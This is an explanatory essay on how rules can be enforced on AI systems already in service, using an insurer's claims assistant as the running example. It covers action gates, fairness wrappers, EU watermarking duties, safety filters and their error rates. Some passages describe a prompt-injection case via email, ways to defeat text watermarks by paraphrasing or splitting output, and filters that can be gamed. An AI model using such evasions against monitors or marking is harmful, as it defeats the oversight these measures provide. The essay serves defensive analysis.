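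In return, the guarantee covers every possible sequence of proposals. A payment gate that meets the theorem's conditions keeps working if the supplier replaces the model, because the proof doesn't depend on what any particular model tends to propose. An enforceable property is a rule that a filter can guarantee by watching behaviour and blocking the first step that would break it.

Ray's Proposition 1 shows that, because of irreversibility, Ray's gate can enforce strictly fewer rules than an edit automaton can. One rule that only the edit automaton can enforce is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. It does this by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. The gate has to decide about the payment at once. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an assistant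 that was about to confirm. Substituting another action doesn't help, because one with the same effect raises the same problem and one with a different effect is not what the assistant legitimately proposed.

The insurer can get most of what it wants by rewriting the rule. It could require the assistant to submit the confirmation text first, so that the gate refuses any payment without one and the insurer's own software sends both the payment and the confirmation. Or it could forbid a second payment to a customer until the assistant has confirmed the first, so that each customer has at most one unconfirmed payment. Both rules are safety properties, but they differ slightly from the original, and a confirmation written in advance will be false if the bank then rejects the payment.

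### What the gate has to remember

Ray illustrates the theory with three policies for an email and payments assistant, and they apply almost exactly to the insurer. The assistant must never email personal data to a recipient not on an approved list. It must never pay any recipient more than a set total in one day. After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

The revocation rule needs a single stored fact, which changes from "active" to "revoked". The payment cap needs more, because no single payment shows whether the total has gone over. For each recipient and each day, the gate keeps a running total and adds a proposed payment to it before deciding. With a cap of €6,000, it might work like this:

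| Proposed payment | Stored total | Total if allowed | Decision | New stored total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, garage, €2,500 | €0 | €2,500 | Allow | €2,500 |
| Monday, garage, €3,000 | €2,500 | €5,500 | Allow | €5,500 |
| Monday, garage, €1,200 | €5,500 | €6,700 | Block | €5,500 |
| Monday, Anna, €4,000 | €0 | €4,000 | Allow | €4,000 |
| Monday, garage, €500 | €5,500 | €6,000 | Allow | €6,000 |
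| Tuesday, garage, €1,200 | €0 | €1,200 | Allow | €1,200 |

Every payment here is below €5,000, so a gate that checked each payment only on its own would have let the garage exceed the cap. The blocked €1,200 does not count towards the total because it was never paid.

The details of the rule and its setup matter more than the arithmetic. The date has to come from a clock that the insurer trusts, not from text that the model wrote. If the garage has two bank accounts and the gate stores totals by account number, the garage can receive €12,000. If the insurer switches the gate on at noon with every total at zero, the gate misses that morning's payments. A cap per calendar day also allows €6,000 just before midnight and another €6,000 just after. The theorem still holds in these cases, because it guarantees that the gate enforces the rule as the insurer wrote it.

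Ray also asks whether software can check a rulebook in advance, for instance to find a rule that can never block anything. Software can do this for caps like this one, whose counters only go up. Ray proves that no program can do it in every case if the rules use two counters that can also go down and can be tested for zero. If the insurer wants refunds to lower the running totals, Ray's guarantee that the check will give an answer no longer applies, although the gate itself would still work.

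### Rules that depend on meaning

Enforcing the ban on emailing personal data requires checking both the recipient and the content. Software can check the recipient against a list without error, as long as the list is correct. Deciding whether an email contains personal data is harder. A policy number follows a fixed pattern, but "your neighbour's claim for the fire" identifies someone without naming anyone. Ray leaves that decision to a judge, usually another model, which will miss some violations and block some harmless emails.

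The ban is still formally a safety property, because a breach happens at the moment the email leaves. But Theorem 1 covers only breaches that the judge recognises. If the judge overlooks the neighbour, the gate sends the email even though it is working as designed. The problem is worse for the rule that the assistant must not mislead customers, since two careful people may disagree about whether a reply is misleading.

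The insurer can sometimes replace a judgment about what an email means with a check that software can do exactly. For example, it could let the assistant send unapproved recipients only fixed messages that staff have reviewed, with no free text. This would enforce the ban completely, but it would also block many harmless emails. That might be fine for a bank-details mailbox, but it would make a customer-service assistant much less useful.

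Exact rules can also guarantee less than they appear to. The payment gate checks only that the approval field contains "yes", so it can allow a payment on a claim the handler never read.

### Equal treatment is not a property of one run

If a hiring tool reads a woman's CV and rejects her, nothing in that run shows whether the tool discriminates. To find out, the employer needs to know what the tool would have done with the same CV under a man's name, or how it treats women and men over many applications.

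Schneider had already met this problem with information flow. Whether a program leaks a secret through its output depends partly on what it would have output if the secret had been different. Clarkson and Schneider later generalized such rules as hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) interprets a property as the set of acceptable runs and a hyperproperty as the set of acceptable systems. If a system can produce the set of traces *T*, it satisfies a property *P* when *T* ⊆ *P*, meaning that every run is acceptable. It satisfies a hyperproperty *H* when *T* ∈ *H*, meaning that the set of runs as a whole is acceptable.

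A retrofit that blocks more runs can therefore break a hyperproperty, though it can never break a safety property. For example, if a hiring tool treats men and women alike and the employer adds a filter that rejects any CV with a gap of more than a year, the combination may no longer treat them alike, because more women take long parental leave.

Some hyperproperties concern pairs of runs. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) gives a security example in which any two runs with the same observed inputs must produce the same observed outputs. For the hiring tool, the inputs would be the applicant's qualifications and the output would be the score. The employer can partly check this from outside by running each CV twice, once with the name changed, and sending the application to a person if the scores differ. Schneider's execution monitors could not compare runs this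 way, because he excluded information about alternative runs. He noted that such information would make a mechanism more powerful but left open by how much.

The double run covers only the changes that the employer thinks to test. A CV may reveal sex through a sports club or a school as well as a name. If the tool's scores vary at random, the two runs may also differ even when the change itself had no effect.

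### Fairness over a series of decisions

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by treating a long series of decisions as one trace. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) models each decision as the toss of a coin that may be biased and may change over time. A monitor can track the average outcome so far with one stored number and no assumptions about the coins. It cannot predict the long-run average, because a coin might land tails for any number of tosses and then heads forever, with no earlier sign of the change.

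A wrapper can also use the same average to enforce a requirement, if it is allowed to change decisions. Suppose a hiring tool has screened 100 men and 100 women and shortlisted 40 men and 30 women, and the employer allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the two rates. If the tool rejects the next woman, the women's rate falls to 30/101 and the gap rises to about 10.3 points, just over the limit. The wrapper can shortlist her instead, which raises the women's rate to 31/101 and reduces the gap to about 9.3 points.

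An abrupt wrapper like this does nothing until the limit is close and then takes over completely. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a gentler one that changes decisions at random, with a probability that grows with the imbalance. The simplest version tracks *x*, the share of yes decisions so far. With a target of 0.5, one of the paper's formulas sets the probability of flipping a decision that would move the share further from the target at 4(*x* − 0.5)². At a share of 0.6 the wrapper flips 4 per cent of yes decisions, and at 0.8 it flips 36 per cent.

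They aim for a safety property in the short run, which requires the average to stay within a tolerated range after an initial period, and a liveness property in the long run, which requires it to settle at the desired value. They prove only that the safety property holds with high probability, because both the tool and the wrapper are random. The general bound is also loose. For a target of 0.5 with a tolerance of 0.1, it takes about 11,800 decisions to bring the bound on the probability of a breach at any given moment below 5 per cent. Breaches faded quickly in their simulations, and their design method calculates the early risk more exactly, but the guarantee offers little to a firm that hires forty people a year.

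If 65 per cent of a system's decisions are yes and the target is 50 per cent, the wrapper must flip about 15 per cent of all decisions in the long run. Cano and colleagues show that if the underlying rate changes in an unknown way, perhaps because a vendor retrains the tool, no practical wrapper can make the average settle at a chosen point. It can only keep the average within a range.

Acceptance rates that are fair overall can also be unfair to people who apply late. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on similar wrappers, gives an example in which group A has an acceptance rate of 0.5 over the first 1,000 decisions and group B has 0.35. One of its designs would then permit rates of 0.5 and 0.72 over the next 1,000. If the groups were the same size each time, the overall rates would be 0.5 and about 0.535, which looks balanced. But the later applicants from group A would have faced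 a 22-point disadvantage to make up for decisions about other people.

Automatic correction is hard to recommend for hiring because the employer would need to know each applicant's group, and changing someone's result because of their sex may break equality law. Using the same running totals to alert a person, who then looks into the cause, seems much easier to defend.

### Sorting requirements

Some requirements concern things a wrapper cannot observe, such as how a company obtained its training data. Two models could behave identically even though one was trained on licensed books and the other on pirated copies, and no test of their outputs could tell them apart. If a model recites a chapter word for word, that is good evidence that the chapter was in its training data, but not of how the company got it. To find that out, a regulator has to ask for records or inspect the company.

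The table sorts typical requirements as they are worded. "Only measurable" means that an outsider can gather evidence of breaches and perhaps reduce them, but no filter can guarantee compliance.

| Requirement | From outside | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above €5,000 without a handler's approval | Enforceable | The gate checks the amount and the approval record |
| No more than €6,000 to one recipient in a day | Enforceable | The gate keeps a total for each recipient and day |
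| No messages after the user revokes access | Enforceable | The gate stores one fact |
| A confirmation eventually follows every payment | Only measurable | The gate must decide on the payment first; enforceable if the confirmation has to come before it |
| No personal data to unapproved recipients | Only measurable | The list check is exact, but recognising personal data takes a fallible judge |
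| No misleading replies to customers | Only measurable | The rule turns on meaning, and people may disagree |
| The same score when only the applicant's name changes | Only measurable | The rule compares runs; a double run can check chosen changes |
| Similar shortlisting rates for men and women | Only measurable | The rule covers many decisions; a wrapper can correct the running rates, with high probability and at a cost to individuals |
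| The developer obtained the training data lawfully | Not visible | Models with identical behaviour can have different histories |
| The developer tested the model for dangerous abilities before release | Not visible | An outsider can test the model now, but cannot observe what the developer did then |

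## How laws and standards word requirements that old systems can meet

The insurer could not enforce its rule about payment confirmations until it reworded the rule. Legislators and standards bodies make similar choices about wording whenever they write a requirement, and those choices often determine whether an old system can comply.

### One requirement in three wordings

Suppose a regulator wants to stop insurers' chatbots from promising payments that no claims handler has approved. It could write a rule about the system's design, its output, or a control that the insurer adds.

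| Wording | Example | What an existing system needs | How a firm could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By design | "The provider shall train the model not to promise unapproved payments" | New weights | Train on a few examples and file the paperwork |
| By outcome | "Replies shall not promise unapproved payments" | Anything that works | Test on easy conversations, or refuse to discuss payments |
| By added control | "A check shall hold any reply that promises a payment until it finds a handler's approval" | A filter on replies | Install a filter that recognises one phrase |

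The insurer cannot comply with the design wording because another company owns the model's weights. Such a rule effectively bans the claims assistant unless legislators add an exemption. It may also achieve little for other systems, since a model can go through the prescribed training and still promise payments.

The outcome wording lets the insurer comply by using a filter, a new prompt or more staff. But if the rule is taken literally, a single false promise breaks it, and testing cannot prove that there will never be one. An enforcer who tolerates occasional lapses is applying an unwritten threshold.

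A rule that requires an added control, such as a filter, is the easiest kind to check, because an inspector only has to confirm that the control is there. It is also the easiest kind to meet without protecting anyone. For example, a filter that blocks only the phrase "we will pay" would satisfy the rule but let "the money is on its way" through.

Two EU provisions that reached existing systems on 2 December 2026 combine an outcome with room for added controls, in quite different ways.

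### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act is mainly an outcome rule. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and that people can detect it as AI-generated. Their technical solutions must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. On a literal reading, the allowance for feasibility covers only how well the marking works, so it does not excuse a provider that cannot mark its text at all. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

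The exclusions from the marking duty include source code, messages that pass only between IT systems, and tools that only help with standard editing, according to Interia's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów*. Hamit (2026) reports that output from before 2 August 2026 needs no mark. A long reply from the claims assistant to a customer fits none of these exclusions, so the insurer, as the system's provider, must mark it.

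The Act does not prescribe a method. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a voluntary way to comply. Providers that sign the Code generally put two layers of marking on images, audio, video and "containerised" text (text inside a structured file such as a PDF). One layer is metadata, a note attached to the file, with a digital signature that exposes tampering. The other is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, which can survive if someone removes the metadata.

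Free-form text, such as a chat reply, cannot store metadata, so a watermark is enough. Such text needs a watermark only if it is longer than 200 tokens (words or word fragments), or roughly 150 words, a threshold the drafters discussed with major providers. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says watermarking harms quality only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*).

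The insurer could easily avoid the threshold by splitting a 450-token letter into three 150-token messages, none of which would need a mark. The requirements also depend on file format. HTML files count as containerised text under the Code's glossary, so the assistant's formatted emails may need both layers, while the same words in the chat window need only one.

Signatories must also offer a detection tool, normally for free. They may restrict access to the watermark detector for free-form text to vetted users, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because its results are less reliable. By 2 February 2027, they must have a way for detection tools from different companies to work together.

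Signatories to the Code have to demonstrate low error rates on varied samples and check whether the marks survive cropping, paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attack, but the Code sets no numerical threshold for passing. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test against their own, and the authorities can review the results.

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the Code as adequate. Signing it helps a provider because enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* web page. But recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus confirms that such codes give no presumption of conformity, the legal benefit that comes from following an official harmonised standard. A provider that chooses other methods has to show that those methods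 meet Article 50, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains.

### Which marks an operator can add afterwards

| Measure | Can an operator add it to finished output? |
|---|---|
| Signed metadata on a file | Yes, when the system exports the file |
| Watermark in an image, recording or video | Yes, with a separate tool |
| Watermark in the wording of a text | Only by rewriting the text |
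| Log or fingerprint of past output | Yes, but the Code does not accept it alone |
| Detection tool | Yes for the operator's own marks; a supplier's watermark needs the supplier's key or detector |

An image has so many pixels that a program can slightly change thousands of them without anyone noticing. The owner of an old image generator can therefore add both layers in a wrapper as images leave the system. Text leaves much less room for such changes, because swapping one word in an insurer's letter about a claim may change what the insurer has promised.

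A log would suit the insurer better. The insurer could store every reply and later compare a disputed passage with the stored replies, which would identify an unedited reply almost with certainty. Bontcheva and colleagues allow logging only as a supplement, citing privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of doing it at scale. An outsider would also need the insurer's help to check a passage.

### Why text watermarking depends on the supplier

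As a model writes, decoding software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. The watermark described in Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) changes only the source of the randomness, replacing the ordinary random number with one computed from a secret key and the last few words. Anthropic adapted the method from Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, and methods of this kind go back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

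In Aaronson's scheme, the software uses the key, the preceding words and the candidate itself to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. It then picks the candidate with the largest value of *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the candidate's probability. Suppose the next word is either "overcast", with probability 0.6 and an *r* of 0.4, or "grey", with probability 0.4 and an *r* of 0.8. The results are 0.4^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.22 for "overcast" and 0.8^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.57 for "grey", so the software writes "grey". With other keys or other preceding words it might write "overcast", and across all of them it would do so 60 per cent of the time, which matches the model's probability for that word.

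Anyone with the key can later recompute *r* for each word of a passage. These values average about 0.5 in ordinary text and more in watermarked text, because a high *r* made each word more likely to be chosen. When the model gives a word a probability *p* of 1, that word is chosen whatever its *r*, so it provides no evidence of a watermark. Anthropic's example is the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Short or formulaic passages therefore provide little evidence.

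The software needs every *p* before it picks a word, but the insurer receives only the finished reply, without the alternative words. The insurer could have a second model rewrite each reply with its own watermark. However, that model might introduce errors, and customers would be reading its text instead of the original.

The supplier can add the watermark to an old model fairly easily because, as the machine-learning researcher Raschka notes, the technique works while the model is running and requires no retraining. Only someone who controls the decoding can install it, so an insurer could do so itself if it ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

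### How providers stood at the deadline

About 190 companies and organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. They include Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Meta, according to Clubic's *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*.

By early December Anthropic had extended its text watermark to many older models, including Claude Opus 3, and applied it worldwide. However, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the output of six of these models may not reliably carry the watermark if the customer has changed the temperature or either of two related sampling settings. If the claims assistant ran on one of the six, and the insurer had once lowered the temperature to make replies more consistent, the insurer might be sending unmarked text without knowing it.

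OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described a phased approach in October. Clubic, citing Le Monde, reports that the company switched on its watermark in November for EU users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that companies that build on OpenAI's API have to opt in. An insurer that builds on the API could therefore miss the deadline by leaving its settings unchanged.

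Desmarais reports OpenAI's test results in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules*. A detector set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of passages without a watermark caught about 80 per cent of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and 95 per cent at 400. In a separate evaluation of 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92 to 66 per cent, and replacing up to a quarter cut it to 17 per cent.

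Even with the 1 per cent error rate, most of the detector's flags can be wrong. If 10 out of 1,000 passages of 200 tokens carry the watermark, the detector would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 10 of the other 990.

Nobody can say whether these figures satisfy Article 50(2), because no legal benchmark exists. The drafters could have required, for example, that detectors identify 75 per cent of unedited 200-token passages with no more than 1 per cent false alarms. OpenAI's results suggest this is achievable. A fixed number would date quickly, but the Commission could update it when it reviews the Code, which it already plans to do at least every two years.

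The insurer must also show that its marking works. Under the Code, it may rely on its supplier's tests but keeps final responsibility. Anthropic offers its detector to selected businesses that must check their own output, and tells companies that build on Claude to assess their own duties under Article 50.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

The second provision that began to apply to existing systems on 2 December is the ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

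Many image generators can produce such material, but William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) stresses that capability alone does not trigger the ban. Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce the material. Otherwise, a provider breaks it only if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

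The owner of an old image generator can make it lawful by adding safeguards, and Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus lists examples. Two of them, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, change the model. The others don't require retraining: safe prompt design and output controls, guardrails on users' prompts, content classifiers and filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and a way for people to report material and have the provider act on it. The law firm William Fry doubts that contractual terms alone would be enough.

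According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. An inspector can therefore compare a provider's safeguards with those of similar services. If those services check both the prompt and the finished image, a provider that checks only the prompt will find its choice hard to defend. But a poor filter may pass if the rest of the industry's filters are no better. An unchanged system can also fall short because competitors have improved, which at least gives its owner a reason to keep updating the wrapper.

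"Demonstrably" means that the provider needs evidence, not just a promise in a policy document. The recital does not specify a failure rate, a set of test prompts or how much effort to get around the safeguards they must withstand, beyond what is reasonably foreseeable. On a service that receives 100,000 such attempts a year, a filter that stops 99 per cent of them still lets 1,000 through. That might meet the recital's wording, "sufficiently reduce", but might not meet the article's, "reliably prevent", which is binding.

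Gathering the evidence is delicate because testing whether a system generates child sexual abuse material may produce it. Recital 13 leaves room for legitimate testing where national law provides a defence, so a provider has to check whether one applies before it starts testing. A court could probably use the Article 5(1a) test to tell a service with no filter from one with several good ones, but an engineer could not use it to find out in advance whether a particular filter passes.

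### When a substitute counts as equivalent

PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard for firms that handle card data, allows a compensating control when a system cannot meet a rule as written. A compensating control is an alternative measure that an assessor accepts in place of the prescribed one. The firm must first document a legitimate technical or business constraint, such as old software that cannot encrypt stored card numbers in the required way.

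Under version 4 of PCI DSS, the substitute must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence. It must go beyond what other PCI DSS requirements already demand, and be in proportion to the extra risk of not following the original. It must also work now and in the future, so a firm cannot use one to excuse a check it missed in the past. The firm records all this on a worksheet, and the assessor examines it again at each annual assessment.

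Suppose a regulator requires insurers to train their models not to reveal one customer's data to another. One insurer proposes instead to let its assistant look up only the logged-in customer's file. This serves the rule's purpose better than training would, because the assistant cannot reveal a file it never received. But data protection law probably requires the insurer to restrict access anyway, so a strict assessor would want something more, perhaps a filter on outgoing replies.

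Comparing defences is harder for AI. An assessor can work out roughly what encryption would have prevented, but nobody knows how often a retrained model would still have leaked. Equivalence tests therefore work best when the original rule has a stated purpose and a measurable result.

In 2016 guidance on medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration described compensating controls as safeguards outside the device's design that users can set up in the field. For example, a hospital that cannot patch an infusion pump might move it to a separate network. In 2023 guidance, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum defined a legacy device as one that cannot reasonably be protected against current cybersecurity threats, whatever its age. It advised manufacturers to announce in advance when support will end, because the hospital takes on more of the responsibility after that date.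 The insurer would benefit from the same notice about its language model.

### Certifying the supervisor separately from the AI

Some technical standards let engineers concentrate on a small supervising program instead of proving that a complex one is safe. In aviation, ASTM F3269 describes this approach, called run-time assurance. A complex function, which may be a neural network, generates commands for the aircraft. A simpler monitor checks whether the aircraft will stay within safe limits, and if it won't, a switch transfers control to a recovery function, such as a standard climb. Developers hold the monitor, switch and recovery function to strict safety requirements and the complex function to looser ones. ASTM published the standard for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021.

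A supervisor works if engineers can define the safe limits precisely and it always has a safe action to fall back on. The insurer's payment gate meets both conditions, because the limit is a sum of money and the gate can hold the payment. A rule against misleading customers meets neither, because no formula defines what is misleading and withholding an answer can also mislead. If the supervisor is itself a trained classifier, most of the advantage disappears, because someone has to prove that the classifier is safe.

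ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers functional safety, the discipline behind emergency stops and similar protective systems. It classifies AI partly by its role in the safety function. In the least demanding case, the AI plays no part in that function, and engineers have separated the two so that the AI cannot affect it. The payment gate would qualify only if the assistant could not write to the approval records that the gate reads. The report also describes supervision functions that keep an AI system within safe limits. As a technical report it contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been preparing a three-part successor, TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

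The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper proposing overlays for AI, including generative assistants and agents. The catalogue's wording suits old systems well because it leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. For instance, the control for output filtering requires an organisation to check that output from certain programs matches the expected content, and the organisation specifies which programs. But an organisation can fill in the blanks so narrowly that it changes very little.

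### A model clause for the claims assistant

A regulator could combine these approaches in a rule about false promises of payment:

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | This clause applies to every insurer whose AI system writes to customers about claims, including systems already in service. |
| Observable behaviour | A false promise is a message that reaches a customer and indicates, in any words, that the insurer will pay a claim that no handler has approved. |
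| Threshold | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations about unapproved claims shall contain a false promise, at 95 per cent confidence. Added controls shall hold or block no more than 2 in 100 conversations without one. |
| Test population | The insurer shall draw conversations at random from all those about unapproved claims in the last three months, with no more than one per customer. |
| Evidence | Two people who do not work on the system shall read each conversation. The insurer shall register each test before it starts, report every result, and record the versions of the model and filters. |
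| Review date | The insurer shall repeat the test every twelve months, and after any change to the model, instructions or filters. |

The clause names no technique, so the insurer can comply by adding a filter, improving the prompt or using more handlers. The limit on blocking prevents the insurer from complying by simply blocking all of the assistant's output.

To meet the threshold, the insurer needs about 3,000 conversations with no false promises. If the true rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean result in 3,000 conversations is 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.0497, just under 5 per cent, and it is smaller at any higher rate. A clean result therefore supports a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, and the smallest sample that achieves this is 2,995. If the readers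 find one false promise, the insurer needs a plan that allows for one, which takes about 4,740 conversations.

Even a good system will often fail this test. An assistant with a true rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the rate the clause allows, would produce a clean sample of 3,000 only about 37 per cent of the time. The insurer might be tempted to repeat the test until the assistant passes. An assistant exactly at the limit has a better-than-even chance of at least one clean result in 14 attempts, so the clause requires the insurer to register and report every test.

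The calculation also assumes that the readers notice every false promise and that the transcripts are independent. If the readers miss half of the false promises, a clean sample supports only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 500. Thirty conversations reworded a hundred times each would make 3,000 transcripts but provide little more evidence than the original thirty.

Even a valid result applies only to the population that the insurer sampled. If almost all the conversations were about car repairs, the test provides little evidence about flood claims after a storm. An ordinary three months would also include few customers who deliberately try to trick the assistant into a promise, so the insurer would have to test that separately, with people who are trying to make the assistant fail. Their success rate would depend on their skill and persistence, so the insurer could not treat it as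 the rate for ordinary customers.

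## Filters and action gates: how they work and how well

The insurer will probably use filters to stay within the model clause's limits on false promises and wrongful blocks. Whether that works depends on how well the filters distinguish false promises from ordinary letters.

### A claim for €7,400

A customer sends the assistant a garage's estimate for €7,400 and asks the insurer to pay the garage today. No claims handler has looked at the claim.

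An input filter reads the message and the attached estimate before the model does. It needs to read both because a model may follow instructions hidden in a document. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. The attached estimate is harmless, so the filter lets it through.

The model then writes a reply telling the customer that the claim is approved and the money will arrive tomorrow. It also produces a payment instruction with a recipient, an amount and a claim number.

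The action gate checks the payment instruction. The amount is above €5,000 and no approval is on record, so the gate blocks the payment and puts the claim in a handler's queue. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews similar gates for robots and vehicles and lists five possible decisions: authorise the action, modify it, block it, fall back on something else, or escalate to a person. Here, the insurer's gate combines blocking with escalation.

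The output filter checks the reply last, using the approval record and the gate's decision. These show that the promise is false, so the filter replaces the reply with a message that staff have reviewed. If the insurer had put the filter before the gate, the filter could not have detected that the payment would fail, and the customer might have read that the money was on its way.

The output filter covers everything the assistant writes but can misclassify it, while the gate applies its rule exactly but covers only payments. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes this kind of trade-off between broad coverage with weak enforcement and strong enforcement of limited scope.

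### Keeping a simpler system in reserve

Blocking an action can itself be dangerous, because some machines, such as aircraft in flight, cannot simply stop. The aviation standard's run-time assurance follows Simplex, a design that Lui Sha and other engineers developed in the 1990s. In Simplex, a decision module lets an advanced controller run the machine only while a simpler baseline controller could still take over safely, so the module must switch to the baseline before recovery becomes impossible.

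An example from Or, who runs a company in this field, shows the timing. A warehouse robot is about to move at 1.2 metres per second. Its stopping distance is *vτ* + *v*²/2*a* plus a safety margin, where *v* is its speed, *τ* the reaction delay and *a* the braking rate. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, that comes to 0.3 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.95 metres. If the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the decision module has to refuse the move or lower the speed, for example to 1 metre per second, at which the robot needs about 0.76 metres.

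The arithmetic can be no more accurate than the robot's map. If a pallet is in the aisle and the map doesn't show it, the module will approve the movement and the robot may hit the pallet.

The original Simplex design requires engineers to verify the baseline controller and the switching rule in advance. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging AI advice in industrial plants, describes a later version, Black-Box Simplex, which uses runtime checks to handle controllers whose internals are unavailable. At each step, the advanced controller proposes an action, and the software adds a plan for bringing the machine to safety afterwards. If the software predicts that the whole sequence is safe, the machine carries out the action and stores the plan. If not, it carries out the plan stored at the previous step. The machine therefore always has a checked plan for reaching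 safety, as long as it started with one and the predictions are correct.

The insurer could use its old web form and claims handlers as the reserve system. They could take over safely at any time before a payment is sent, but not afterwards, because the insurer may never get the money back. If the form takes three days to get an answer, it is too slow for a customer whose house has flooded and who needs a hotel that night, so the insurer also needs a staffed phone line.

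### Sending requests to another model

A router can send a sensitive request to a different model instead of blocking it, which amounts to a partial replacement.

Anthropic uses this design for its Claude Fable 5 model. When a classifier detects a request about certain biological topics, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests redirected this way because it judged that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it gave no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change reduced safety, if at all.

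Routing can cause trouble for an insurer that built its software before the router existed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that users of the company's apps see a notice when the model changes and can turn off automatic switching. Companies that use the API have to set up switching themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a success code along with a stop reason. If the insurer's software doesn't check the stop reason, it might send the customer an empty or unfinished letter.

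Anthropic's classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files. A toxicology report attached to an injury claim might therefore trigger a switch even if the customer asked only when the insurer would pay.

### Misses and false blocks

A filter can make two kinds of mistake. Its miss rate is the share of violating cases that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted cases that it stops. As with the watermark detector's flags, most of a filter's blocks can be wrong even when both rates are low.

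Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day and 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000, break a rule. Its filter misses 5 per cent of the violating requests and blocks 0.5 per cent of the 999,000 permitted ones. Each day the filter catches 950 violations, misses 50 and wrongly blocks 4,995 requests. Only 950 of its 5,945 blocks, about 16 per cent, are correct.

The service can improve that share by blocking less. Suppose the filter rates each request as high, medium or low risk. A high rating goes to 80 per cent of violating requests and 0.1 per cent of permitted ones, a medium rating to 15 per cent and 0.4 per cent, and a low rating to the rest. The service could then choose among these rules:

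| What the filter blocks | Miss rate | False-block rate | Caught per day | Wrongly blocked per day | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 20% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| High, and half of medium at random | 12.5% | 0.3% | 875 | 2,997 | 23% |
| High and medium | 5% | 0.5% | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Everything | 0% | 100% | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |

Ray's Theorem 2 applies a result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. For each piece of evidence, the filter's designer calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the rate of that evidence among violating requests divided by its rate among permitted ones. Here the ratio is 800 for a high rating, 37.5 for a medium one and about 0.05 for a low one. The best rule blocks cases in descending order of this ratio, choosing at random at the boundary if necessary. For any given miss rate, no other rule using the same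 evidence has a lower false-block rate. These best combinations of miss rate and false-block rate form the Neyman–Pearson frontier.

A second filter therefore cannot take the service past the frontier if both filters use the same evidence and the first already uses it as well as possible. New evidence can take the service past the frontier. For example, a filter that checks only the words "we will pay" cannot reliably determine whether they are true, but one that also checks the approval record may be able to.

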